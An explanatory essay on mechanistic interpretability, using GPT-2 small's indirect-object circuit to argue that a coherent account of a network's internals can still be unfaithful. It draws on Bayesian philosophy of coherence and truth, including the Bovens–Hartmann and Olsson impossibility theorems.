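# Why a coherent mechanistic explanation of a model may still be wrong

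## What is a mechanistic explanation, and in what ways can it be wrong?

A neural network is a computer program made of simple arithmetic, with a few thousand to many billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, but nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to complete a sentence, and in most cases nobody knows it. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out that method by examining the network's internals. A mechanistic explanation is an account of which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour and what each part computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes studies of much smaller networks from the 1980s in the field's history, though the name came later.

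Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can read every number in a network exactly, repeat any computation perfectly and change whatever they like partway through. But they lack a way to turn these facts into a description that a person can follow. Any such description leaves out nearly all of the facts, and it can be wrong in what it keeps as well as in what it omits.

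### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 entries. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in them. A token's original numbers plus everything the layers have added so far make up what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The stream carries information between layers but does no processing itself. Whatever an early layer adds stays there for later layers to read, unless a layer in between cancels it.

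Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes how strongly to draw on, or "attend" to, the current token and each earlier one. It then takes a weighted mix of information from their running sums and adds it to the current token's running sum. Separate sets of numbers inside the head control where it reads from and what information it moves. The MLP works on one token position at a time, transforming the information already there. Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding MLPs than heads, and left MLPs out of most of their analysis. After the last layer, a final step converts the running sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

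A component's activation is the set of numbers it outputs on a given input. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each of these 144 heads produces an activation at every token.

A circuit is a subset of these components, and the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism for a particular task. The idea goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020), which argued that the connections between neurons in image-recognition networks contain meaningful algorithms.

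### The circuit for indirect objects

In November 2022, Wang, Variengien and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary English in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In their example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time.

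GPT-2 small was already old and modest in size in 2022, and today's models are far larger, but researchers still study its IOI circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) called it the most studied language-model circuit, and *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) used IOI as a test case on the same network of 124 million parameters.

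Wang and colleagues proposed that the network finds the names, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They attributed these steps to 26 attention heads.

| Group | Heads | Job, according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and record where |
| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
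| Name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the regular name movers are out of action |

In this account of the example sentence, duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the running sum. A second route provides the same information through a previous-token head, which marks the word "went" as the one that follows "John", and an induction head at the second "John", which detects that mark. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads use this information to suppress the name movers' attention to "John", so the name movers attend to "Mary" and raise its score. Wang and colleagues found that the suppression signal carries both the repeated name and its position, and that the position matters more.

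The account is easy to believe, though some of the reasons are better than others. The recipe is what a person might do if asked to solve the task by rule. But Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because it has such a recipe, so a reader is half persuaded before seeing any evidence about the network. The pieces also fit together. The S-inhibition heads sit in layers 7 and 8 and the name movers in layers 9 and 10, so the signal can flow in the direction the account requires, and each group supplies what the next one uses. The group names also make the account easier to believe, because calling a head a "name mover" assumes a conclusion about what it does.

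Other evidence for the explanation does not depend on its coherence. Wang and colleagues checked what each name mover head would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Duplicate-token heads also attended to earlier copies of a token in strings of random tokens, not just in sentences about Mary and John.

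The same paper acknowledges several gaps in its explanation. Some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads were skipped for lack of time, and the paper cannot explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. It also sets aside the MLP layers, although the network cannot do the task at all with every MLP layer after the first one disabled. These gaps are hard to notice while reading, because the account of finding, suppressing and copying names seems complete without the MLP layers.

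### Ablation and patching

Where a head attends shows what it has access to. Researchers test whether the network uses what the head provides by interfering with the computation and seeing what changes.

Ablation replaces a component's activation with something uninformative. For example, to ablate head 9.9, one of the name movers, on the sentence about the drink, researchers run the network up to that head at the final "to", replace the head's output, and let the later layers run as usual. If the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" narrows, the head was contributing to the answer. The simplest substitute is a row of zeros, but later parts of the network may depend on the head's usual level of output. Wang and colleagues therefore substituted the head's average output over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This average removes the information about which name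 the head was carrying but keeps the information that it was carrying a name.

Activation patching takes the substitute activations from a run on one other input. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for beginners using two sentences and three runs. For IOI, the second sentence could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which changes the answer to "John". Researchers first run the network on this altered sentence and save what the S-inhibition heads output at the last word. They then run it on the original sentence and note the answer. Finally, they run the original again with the saved outputs pasted in. If those heads carry the information about which name to avoid, the network should now shift away from "Mary" and towards "John". Researchers also call this operation a resampling ablation when they use it to knock out a behaviour.

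What activation patching reveals depends heavily on the second sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare the options for IOI in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Replacing "Mary" with "Alice" throughout reveals where the network represents the identity of the names. Swapping who gives and who receives reveals where it tracks the indirect object. Changing all the names to three different ones reveals nearly everything relevant. Patching cannot detect a component that does the same thing for both sentences, however important it is, because pasting in its activation changes nothing.

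### Four kinds of error

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides explaining a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. Mistakes can occur at any step. It helps to distinguish four kinds, because a test that catches one may miss another.

An explanation can name the wrong parts. Suppose a small network sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and a researcher labels one head the sentiment head because it always attends to words like "dreadful". But no later layer uses that head's output, and the classification depends on a different head two layers further on. Ablation exposes this mistake quickly, since removing the labelled head changes nothing. The problem is harder if heads are the wrong units to begin with. Sharkey and colleagues note that one head can do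 several unrelated jobs, and that several heads may share a single representation. Any list of heads would then include both too much and too little.

An explanation can identify the right parts of a model but be wrong about what they compute. Imagine a network that decides whether a number from 1 to 99 is a multiple of nine. A researcher correctly finds the one layer that matters, but reports that it divides by nine and checks for a remainder. The layer actually adds the digits and checks whether the total is 9 or 18. The two methods give the same answer for all 99 numbers. Ablating the layer would ruin the network's performance either way, so ablation can't distinguish them. The researcher would have to examine the intermediate values, because 1 and 19 leave the same remainder when divided by nine, but their digits add up to 1 and 10.

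Missing parts are harder to notice, because everything the explanation includes may be correct. For example, a mail filter might flag a message if the sender's address looks forged or, by a separate route, if the wording resembles a known scam. If every scam in the test set has both features, an explanation of the wording route alone will reproduce all of the filter's decisions but omit half of its mechanism.

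Something like this happened with IOI. GPT-2 small occasionally picks the wrong name, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the 26-head circuit makes the same errors. With everything outside the circuit averaged out, the circuit agreed with the full network on nearly all of its correct answers but on only about 15 per cent of its errors. On the other errors, the circuit gave the right name. Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads to put back. Adding 63, each a head at a particular position in the sentence, raised agreement on errors from 14 to 75 per cent on fresh sentences and lowered agreement on correct answers by less than half a percentage point. Some gain was expected because the search targeted errors, but random additions of matched size did worse. The network made only 225 errors in a test set of 26,000, which helps explain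 how a circuit could miss most of them and still look good. The omitted heads affect which name the network picks, but the three-step recipe has no role for them.

An explanation can also be correct for the inputs tested but claim to cover more. For example, a researcher might test a network that forms English plurals on "cat", "table" and "window", and find the parts that add an "s". The explanation is true of regular nouns but false of plurals in general, because the network uses a different set of parts for "mouse" and "child". Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results hold only for the kinds of sentences in the experiment. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, so the warning applies widely. IOI is one such task. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and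 Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 small still prefers the right name about 89 per cent of the time when both names occur twice, although the recipe gives no answer in that case.

The boundary between these last errors is not sharp. Parts of the model left out of a circuit may do nothing on a narrow set of sentences but matter on a wider one, so the circuit can be complete for the first set and incomplete for the second. Whether the error lies in the circuit or in the claim about it depends on the scope claimed for it.

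### Plausible, coherent, faithful

None of the invented explanations above would seem odd to a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that researchers had often conflated: plausibility, which is how well an explanation convinces people, and faithfulness, which is how well it matches the computation the network performs. They argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the network would already understand the network and not need the explanation.

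An explanation can also be useful without being correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each of a model's answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with nonsense highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached any answer.

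Coherence, a third property, is how well the claims in an explanation fit one another. Coherent explanations are often plausible, but an explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a casual reader might be persuaded that a head in layer 3 suppresses a name by using a signal from a head in layer 9. That explanation is incoherent, because within a single pass layer 3 finishes before layer 9 begins. For a real example of the opposite case, Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves. That account is coherent and describes what the network does, but hardly anyone would have found it plausible in advance, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

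An explanation causes trouble when it is plausible and coherent but not faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on how to explain language models, describes a standing risk that an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still miss the steps that led to the output. The multiple-of-nine example is an explanation of this type, and it also shows why matching outputs is not enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that yields the same outputs as the network from one whose steps match the network's internal steps. Only the second is faithful in the sense used here. Despite its name, a faithfulness score measures how well a circuit reproduces the outputs, not whether its steps match the network's.

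Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Every explanation simplifies, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find an input on which it doesn't match the network. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. That seems the right way to judge the explanation of the IOI circuit. Direct tests of copying support its account of the name movers, its account of the S-inhibition heads is partial, and it leaves the MLP layers almost entirely unexplained.

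Coherence is easier to check than faithfulness. With only the list of claims and some knowledge of the architecture, a researcher can check whether each part receives the inputs that its supposed function requires. Checking faithfulness takes experiments on the network, and people can disagree about how to interpret the results. Researchers may therefore be tempted to treat a good fit among the claims as evidence that they are true. Philosophers have used probability to study the general form of this inference.

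## Are claims that fit together more likely to be true?

The standard example of inferring truth from coherence is a court case. One unreliable witness places John at the scene of a robbery, another says he owns a gun, and a third says he paid a large sum into his bank account soon afterwards. No single statement would show that John is guilty, but together they make him look guilty. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, uses the case to ask whether, other things being equal, a more coherent set of statements is also more likely to be true as a whole. If so, coherence is truth-conducive.

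In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic argument that claims that fit together are more likely to be true. If witnesses who have not conferred tell the same story, either the story is true or they all chose the same falsehood by chance, which is unlikely because there are so many possible falsehoods. The argument requires the witnesses to be independent, meaning that what each one reports depends only on whether that witness's own claim is true, not on the other claims or reports. Each witness must also be individually credible, so that a report raises the probability of the claim at least a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives a proof that agreement between independent witnesses with no credibility does not make their claim more probable. If a report is just as likely when the claim is false as when it is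 true, it leaves the claim's probability unchanged, and so does a second such report that agrees with it.

Few philosophers think coherence is much evidence of truth without conditions like these. As Olsson remarks, a well-composed novel may be far more coherent than reality. The theorems below are more troubling because they show that, even when both conditions hold, there is no general rule that more coherent claims are more likely to be true.

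### Three measures of coherence

Comparing the coherence of sets of claims requires a coherence measure, a formula that turns the probabilities of the claims into a degree of coherence. Olsson shows that the joint probability, the chance that every claim in the set is true, is not an adequate measure because two sets can have the same joint probability but differ in coherence. Suppose two witnesses each say that Steve committed the robbery, while two others say "Steve, Martin or David" and "Steve, John or James". If there was only one robber, each pair of statements is jointly true only if Steve did it, so the joint probabilities are equal. Yet the witnesses who simply name Steve agree much better.

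Tomoji Shogenji proposed a different measure in 1999. It compares the joint probability with what it would be if the claims had nothing to do with one another:

Shogenji = P(all true) ÷ [P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim n)]

A score above 1 means the claims are true together more often than if they were independent, and a score below 1 means less often.

Olsson and David Glass independently proposed measuring overlap, which is the share of situations where all the claims are true, out of those where at least one is true.

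Olsson–Glass = P(all true) ÷ P(at least one true)

This score runs from 0 to 1. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, combine the two ideas. They divide the actual overlap by the overlap the claims would have if they were independent and each kept its own probability:

Hartmann–Trpin = Olsson–Glass score ÷ Olsson–Glass score under independence

Here 1 is again the neutral value. If there are ten equally likely suspects for the robbery, the measures work out as follows.

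| Statements by two witnesses | Shogenji | Olsson–Glass | Hartmann–Trpin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "Steve" | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| Both say "Steve, Martin or David" | 3.3 | 1 | 5.7 |
| "Steve, Martin or David" and "Steve, John or James" | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The Olsson–Glass measure gives its top score whenever statements agree completely. Shogenji's measure gives a higher score to agreement on one name than to agreement on a list of three. Olsson thinks both have some appeal, because the first captures how far statements agree and the second captures how striking the agreement is.

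Each of these older measures has known defects. The claims that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety lives on the ground fit together badly, and adding the claim that Tweety is a penguin should improve the fit. But the Olsson–Glass score can never rise when a claim is added, because the probability that all the claims are true cannot rise and the probability that at least one is true cannot fall. Shogenji's measure can miss support between pairs of claims. Three claims can support one another in pairs even though the joint probability of all three is what independence would predict. Shogenji's measure gives such a set a neutral score of 1, while the Hartmann–Trpin score is above 1.

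The measures can also rank the same sets in opposite orders. Hartmann and Trpin imagine two versions of a party, and in each, witnesses report that both Mr A and Ms B attended. In the first version, Mr A is 90 per cent likely to go, and Ms B, who avoids him, is 60 per cent likely to go if he does and 90 per cent if he doesn't. In the second, Mr A is only 10 per cent likely to go, and Ms B, who likes him, is 50 per cent likely to go if he does and 10 per cent if he doesn't. Intuitively, the reports fit together better in the second version. The Olsson–Glass measure gives the opposite ranking, with scores of 0.55 for the first version and 0.26 for the second, because both guests were likely to attend the first party anyway. The Hartmann–Trpin measure gives 0.93 and 4.2, which matches the intuition.

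Other philosophers have tried to fix the overlap measure by averaging over smaller groups of claims within the set. Hartmann and Trpin object that one such measure takes 28,501 calculations for ten claims and about 1.7 billion for twenty. Their own measure uses only the probability of each claim, the probability that all are true and the probability that all are false. But four claims can be positively correlated in every combination and still score slightly below 1 on it. Philosophers have not agreed on a best measure, but the main theorem on coherence and truth does not depend on choosing one.

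### What reports do to the probabilities

In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann (2006) consider several independent, equally reliable sources, each of which reports one claim. They measure a source's reliability as r = 1 − q/p, where p is the chance that the source reports its claim if the claim is true, and q is the chance that it does so if the claim is false. A source with r = 0 is worthless. At r = 0.9, a source is ten times as likely to report its claim if the claim is true as if it is false.

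Before any reports arrive, the set of n claims has a list of weights, a0, a1 and so on up to an, where ai is the probability that exactly i of the claims are false. So a0 is the joint probability, and the weights add up to 1. Now suppose that every source reports its claim. If all the claims are true, no source has made a mistake. If one claim is false, one source has reported a falsehood, which makes the whole pattern of reports less likely by a factor of 1 − r. Two false claims reduce it by that factor twice, because the sources err independently. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, then gives

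P(all true, given the reports) = a0 ÷ [a0 + a1(1 − r) + a2(1 − r)² + … + an(1 − r)ⁿ]

This is the posterior probability of the set, meaning its probability given the reports. The formula has no separate term for coherence, so any effect of coherence has to come through the weights.

### The Bovens–Hartmann theorem

Bovens and Hartmann prove that four assumptions, each of which sounds reasonable, cannot all hold:

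- Separability: the more coherent a set of reported claims is, the more justified we are in believing it, other things being equal.
- Holism: coherence is a property of sets of claims, including sets with several members.
- Ordering: for any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other, and these comparisons are consistent with one another.
- Probabilism: how coherent a set is depends only on the probabilities of its claims and their combinations.

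In one pair of claims, the probabilities that both, exactly one or neither is true are 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. In a second pair, they are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. If sources with reliability r = 0.9 report the claims, the probability that both are true rises to 0.74 for the first pair and 0.85 for the second, even though the second pair started with the lower joint probability. At r = 0.5, the second pair is less likely to be true, by 0.29 to 0.35. So whichever pair someone calls more coherent, it is the less probable one at some level of reliability.

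A defender of coherence can object that other things were not equal here, because one pair was twice as likely as the other to begin with. Bovens and Hartmann accept this objection for pairs. If two pairs start with the same joint probability, the more coherent pair is always more probable after the reports, at least on the measures then in use. But with three claims, the more coherent set can still end up less probable. In the example below, both sets start with a joint probability of 0.05.

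| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Posterior at r = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Posterior at r = 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Shogenji score | 2.20 | 0.69 |
| Olsson–Glass score | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Hartmann–Trpin score | 3.09 | 0.58 |

We, not Bovens and Hartmann, calculated the coherence scores in the last three rows. We assumed that each weight divides evenly among the claims, so each claim in Set A, for example, has a 0.10 probability of being the only false one. All three measures then rank Set A as more coherent, but at r = 0.9 it is less likely to be true.

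At r = 0.9, the weight on exactly one false claim in Set A falls from 0.30 to 0.03. The weight on two false claims falls from 0.10 to 0.001, and on three from 0.55 to 0.00055. The weight on all three claims being true stays at 0.05. Dividing this by the new total, 0.08155, gives a probability of 0.61 that they are all true. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about a single false claim. For Set B, the reduced weights on one, two and three false claims are 0.02, 0.007 and 0.00005, which leave less doubt overall.

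Set A is coherent largely because its claims tend to be false together, as its last weight of 0.55 shows. This matters when the sources are poor, because they might well have reported three falsehoods. With good sources that possibility is negligible, so the comparison depends on how likely each set is to be almost right. Set A is more probable at every reliability below 0.8, and Set B is more probable at every reliability above 0.8.

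Bovens and Hartmann show how to construct other such pairs for sets of more than three claims. Small changes to the weights of one set produce a second set with the same joint probability, and which of the two is more probable switches at r = 0.5.

In *The Impossibility of Coherence*, Olsson (2005) points out a gap in the argument. A measure could give equal scores to any two sets whose order of probability depends on reliability. It would then never rank the less probable of the two as more coherent. None of the three measures above does this, since all of them give Set A and Set B very different scores. Anyone who accepts a measure that does must also say that claims that tend to be true or false together are no more coherent than claims of which usually only some are true.

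Bovens and Hartmann would give up Ordering, which they call the weakest link. There may be no answer to which of two sets is more coherent, so they developed a partial ranking that leaves such pairs unranked. They later concede, in *Coherence and the Role of Specificity* (2005), that it sometimes leaves two sets unranked even when one seems intuitively more coherent. Another option is to drop Probabilism, as Paul Thagard does by treating coherence as a matter of explanatory links.

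### Olsson's theorem

Olsson's own theorem is about the simplest possible kind of agreement, in which two witnesses report the same claim. Each witness is either perfectly reliable or a guesser, who makes the claim with a probability equal to its prior probability whether or not it is true. Nobody knows which kind a particular witness is. If the claim has prior probability h, and each witness has probability q of being reliable, the two reports raise its probability to

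(h + q(1 − h))² ÷ (h + q²(1 − h))

Suppose two witnesses accuse the same person, in one case from 100 equally likely suspects and in another from five. If each witness has a 1 per cent chance of being reliable, the accusation is about 4 per cent likely to be true with 100 suspects and 22 per cent with five. If the chance is 10 per cent, the figures are 60 and 38 per cent. Two witnesses who are guessing will rarely pick the same person out of 100, so agreement there is stronger evidence that the witnesses are reliable. But with 100 suspects, the accusation starts from a much lower probability. Which effect is larger depends on how likely the witnesses were to be reliable before they agreed.

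Shogenji's measure gives these cases scores of 100 and 5, so the accusation it scores higher is the less probable one when the witnesses are very unreliable. A measure with the opposite ranking would be wrong when they are somewhat more reliable. Olsson proves that every measure that gives different scores to agreements on claims with different prior probabilities is wrong at some level of reliability. The Olsson–Glass measure avoids this problem by giving both cases a score of 1, so it's no help in deciding which accusation to believe.

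The two theorems differ in what they hold fixed. Bovens and Hartmann fix the reliability of the sources and the joint probability of the claims, and their example uses claims that differ in content. Olsson lets the prior probability vary and allows the reports themselves to help establish how reliable the sources are. Olsson considers the results logically unrelated. The Bovens–Hartmann example is closer to mechanistic explanations, because the claims in an explanation are about different parts of a network and rarely repeat one another. However, Olsson's treatment of reliability is more realistic, since researchers are often unsure how far to trust a method.

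### Changing what counts as "other things equal"

Meijs and Douven (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, argue that both theorems depend on questionable background assumptions. They too point out that a defender of coherence can treat awkward cases as ties. On Olsson's theorem, they see nothing wrong with a measure that rates all cases of complete agreement as equally coherent, since many people think they are.

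Meijs and Douven think that Bovens and Hartmann's framework allows a real counterexample. One set of claims is that this chair is brown, that electrons are negatively charged and that today is Thursday. The other is that this bird is black, that it is a crow and that it has a lifelong mate. Meijs and Douven assign probabilities that make the two sets equally likely before any source reports them. The claims about the bird support one another and the others are independent, so the bird set is clearly more coherent. Yet at some levels of source reliability, the unrelated claims are more likely to be true once they have been reported.

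Meijs and Douven respond by changing the "other things equal" clause. Bovens and Hartmann compare sets that have the same joint probability. Meijs and Douven suggest comparing sets whose individual claims have the same probabilities, and letting the joint probability vary. They argue that coherence should show up in the joint probability, because if the claims are equally likely one by one, the set that fits together better is more likely to be true as a whole. Sets A and B are no longer a counterexample under this condition, because each claim in Set A has a probability of 0.28 and each claim in Set B has a probability of 0.42. Meijs and Douven knew of no counterexample that met their condition, but they had no proof that none exists.

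Their clause works for two claims. With the individual probabilities fixed, all three measures rise with the joint probability, and so does the posterior at every level of reliability. But the clause is not enough for larger sets, as another of our own calculations shows. Take two sets of three claims, where each claim has a probability of 0.3. In the first set the claims are independent, so the weights for all three, exactly two, exactly one and none being true are 0.027, 0.189, 0.441 and 0.343. In the second set the claims are linked, and the weights are 0.03, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.52, again divided evenly among the combinations. Any two of the linked claims are true together with probability 0.15, compared with 0.09 for the independent claims. All three measures score the linked set higher. After the reports, the linked set is slightly more probable than the independent set at r = 0.5 (0.101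 against 0.098), but less probable at r = 0.9 (0.44 against 0.53).

Meijs and Douven could fairly reply that the linked set is not clearly more coherent. Any two of its claims support each other, but two together lower the probability of the third from 0.3 to 0.2. This suggests that a better notion of fit would consider both the joint probability of the claims and how strongly any two support the third. Among sets of three interchangeable claims, a set that is higher on both measures is more probable at every level of reliability. But a researcher would then need to know how combinations of claims affect the probability of the others, which is far more than a general impression that the claims fit together.

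Olsson has a more basic objection to clauses of this kind. To study the effect of coherence while holding something else fixed, one should be able to vary the two independently, but fixing the probabilities of the claims restricts how coherent the set can be. Meijs and Douven answer that coherence can still vary widely within the restricted range. For example, if the joint probability is fixed at 0.05, Shogenji's measure can take any value from 0.05 upwards. Their answer seems right only up to a point, because if the individual probabilities are fixed as well, Shogenji's measure cannot vary at all.

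Schupbach (2007), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, also finds plausible ceteris paribus clauses that avoid the Bovens–Hartmann result, and argues that the choice of clause should depend on the coherence measure. Stefan Schubert later claimed that these conditions contradict one another, and Schupbach (2015), in *The Possibility of Coherentism and the Stringency of Ceteris Paribus Conditions*, replied that his attempted proof is fallacious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, changing the clause is perhaps the least problematic way to challenge the theorems' premises, but it can go too far, because coherence becomes truth-conducive by definition if enough is held fixed.

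### Weaker links between coherence and truth

Roche, in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence*, defends a more modest connection between coherence and truth than a ranking: learning that a person's beliefs are coherent raises the probability that any given one of them is true. If a particular belief is true, it is more likely that all the person's beliefs are true, and so more likely that they are consistent. Coherent beliefs have to be consistent, so coherence is more likely too. Probabilistic support always works in both directions, so coherence also makes the particular belief more likely to be true.

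The steps do not automatically combine, because one claim can support a second, and the second a third, without the first supporting the third. For example, learning that a playing card is a heart makes it more likely to be red, and learning that a card is red makes it more likely to be a diamond, but no heart is a diamond. Roche therefore needs further conditions to rule out such cases. The only background knowledge the argument assumes is that the person holds the belief. It assumes nothing about how reliable or independent the person's beliefs are.

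The theorems do not contradict Roche's result, because Roche does not claim that more coherence means more probability or that coherent beliefs are probably true. But the increase in probability may be very small. Suppose that 1 per cent of the explanations proposed for a network's behaviour are true, and that every true one is coherent. If 80 per cent of the false ones are also coherent, learning that an explanation is coherent raises its probability from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. If only 20 per cent of the false ones are coherent, the probability rises to nearly 5 per cent. The value of coherence as evidence therefore depends heavily on the share of false explanations that are coherent. That share is likely to be high when researchers keep revising an explanation until its parts fit.

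Shogenji (2007), in *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, tries to explain why people find the connection between coherence and truth so convincing when the theorems go against it. The paper considers a hypothesis supported by several independent pieces of evidence. The probability of the hypothesis depends entirely on how likely it was beforehand and how strongly each piece supports it, so the fit among the pieces adds nothing further. But pieces that each support the hypothesis strongly also tend to fit together well, which makes coherence a sign of strong individual support.

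Suppose a hypothesis starts at 50 per cent, and each of two pieces of evidence has a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false. Their Shogenji coherence score is 1.36, and together they raise the hypothesis to 94 per cent. If the evidence is weaker, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the score drops to 1.04 and the hypothesis reaches only 69 per cent. Coherence and probability fall together, but someone who knows the individual probabilities can calculate both final probabilities without calculating coherence.

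Shogenji concludes that this undermines the idea that coherence justifies belief in its own right. That seems correct for someone who knows how strong each piece of evidence is. People often don't know, and then coherence can be a sign of strong evidence, as smoke is a sign of a fire nobody can see. It would stop being a sign of strong evidence if something else were producing the fit. Shogenji's argument is also about how well pieces of evidence fit together, not how well the claims of an explanation do. A circuit's parts can fit together well even if the experiments behind it have little to do with one another.

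### How often does coherence point the right way?

Angere (2007), in *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification*, argues that coherence can be a useful indicator of probability without being infallible, as long as the exceptions are rare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Angere found in simulations that, for almost all the established measures of coherence, higher coherence goes with higher probability in most cases, though some measures do better than others.

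Hartmann and Trpin ask instead how well coherence separates true sets of claims from false ones. Hartmann co-authored the impossibility theorem, so this is partly an attempt to say what coherence is good for in spite of it. Their simulation creates between 5 and 100 possible worlds, gives each a random probability, and makes one of them the actual world. Each claim is true in a random selection of worlds, and a set counts as true only if every claim in it is true in the actual world. There would be no reason for coherence to track truth if the claims had no connection to reality, so each claim comes with a piece of evidence that is true in the actual world and makes the claim more likely. The claim itself may still be false.

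They varied the number of claims from two to seven and fixed the joint probability at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. For each combination of number of claims, joint probability and number of worlds, they generated 100 sets of claims, tested how well each measure predicted which were true, and repeated the procedure 100 times. They compared their own measure with the Olsson–Glass measure and two of the versions that average over smaller groups of claims, but not with Shogenji's measure.

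Hartmann and Trpin judge each measure by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true set has a higher coherence score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect measure would score 1. They present the results in graphs, without a table of success rates, and the curves lie between roughly 0.56 and 0.72 when averaged over all the set sizes and joint probabilities. Every measure did better than chance. Their own had the best average, but for sets of two, three or four claims the differences between measures were not statistically significant. For larger sets, their measure and the most elaborate of the averaging measures performed about equally well, and both were significantly better than the other two.

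This is evidence that coherence can track truth, but only weakly. At an AUC of 0.7, someone who always picked the more coherent of two sets of claims, one true and one false, would be wrong three times in ten. Hartmann and Trpin describe coherence as a guide for when more direct evidence is unavailable. The simulated claims were random, and no one had selected or adjusted them to fit together, so the success rates may not carry over to explanations that people have designed to be coherent.

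### What the theorems leave standing

The theorems rule out a general rule for comparing sets by their coherence, but they do not make coherence worthless or count against evidence that comes from several sources. In the Bovens–Hartmann example, three reports with a reliability of 0.9 raised the probability of both sets from 5 per cent to more than 60 per cent, although the less coherent set gained slightly more. It also remains true, as Lewis observed, that when two witnesses are independent and each is somewhat credible, their agreement supports a claim more strongly than either report would alone.

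Checking for coherence is most reliable when an explanation fails the check. Claims that contradict one another have a joint probability of zero, so their posterior probability is also zero, however reliable the sources are. The explanation in which a head in layer 3 uses a signal from layer 9 fails in this way. Milder tension between claims is weaker evidence against them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that signs of incoherence are often a good reason to consider revising one's beliefs. An explanation whose parts fit together has passed a test that some false explanations fail, but the more false explanations that would also pass, the less its coherence supports it.

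## Does evidence about a circuit meet the conditions under which coherence counts?

Lewis's argument for trusting agreement requires witnesses who are independent and individually credible. For a circuit, the methods used to study it play the role of witnesses. Researchers look at where a head attends, patch activations from one run into another, and work out which words a head's output makes more likely. Many also use probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact, such as which name occurred twice, from a component's activation. We say a method "reports" a claim about the circuit when its result supports that claim. We know of no paper that applies the coherence theorems to circuits, so the comparison is ours, as are the calculations below that have no citation.

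Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, require each independent source to respond only to the claim it reports on. A neural network can violate this condition however careful the researcher is. In the IOI circuit, backup name movers copy the name when the regular name movers are ablated, so the effect of ablating a name mover depends on what the backups do. The evidence for one claim therefore depends on the truth of another. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, add that how much a network compensates for an ablation varies from input to input.

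### What each method can report

Credibility is also a problem, because most methods provide evidence for something weaker than the claim they are used to support. An attention pattern shows where a head could be getting information, a successful probe shows that the information is present, and an ablation shows that the head matters, but none of these shows what the head does with the information. Hu and colleagues give an example from human vision, where researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise it.

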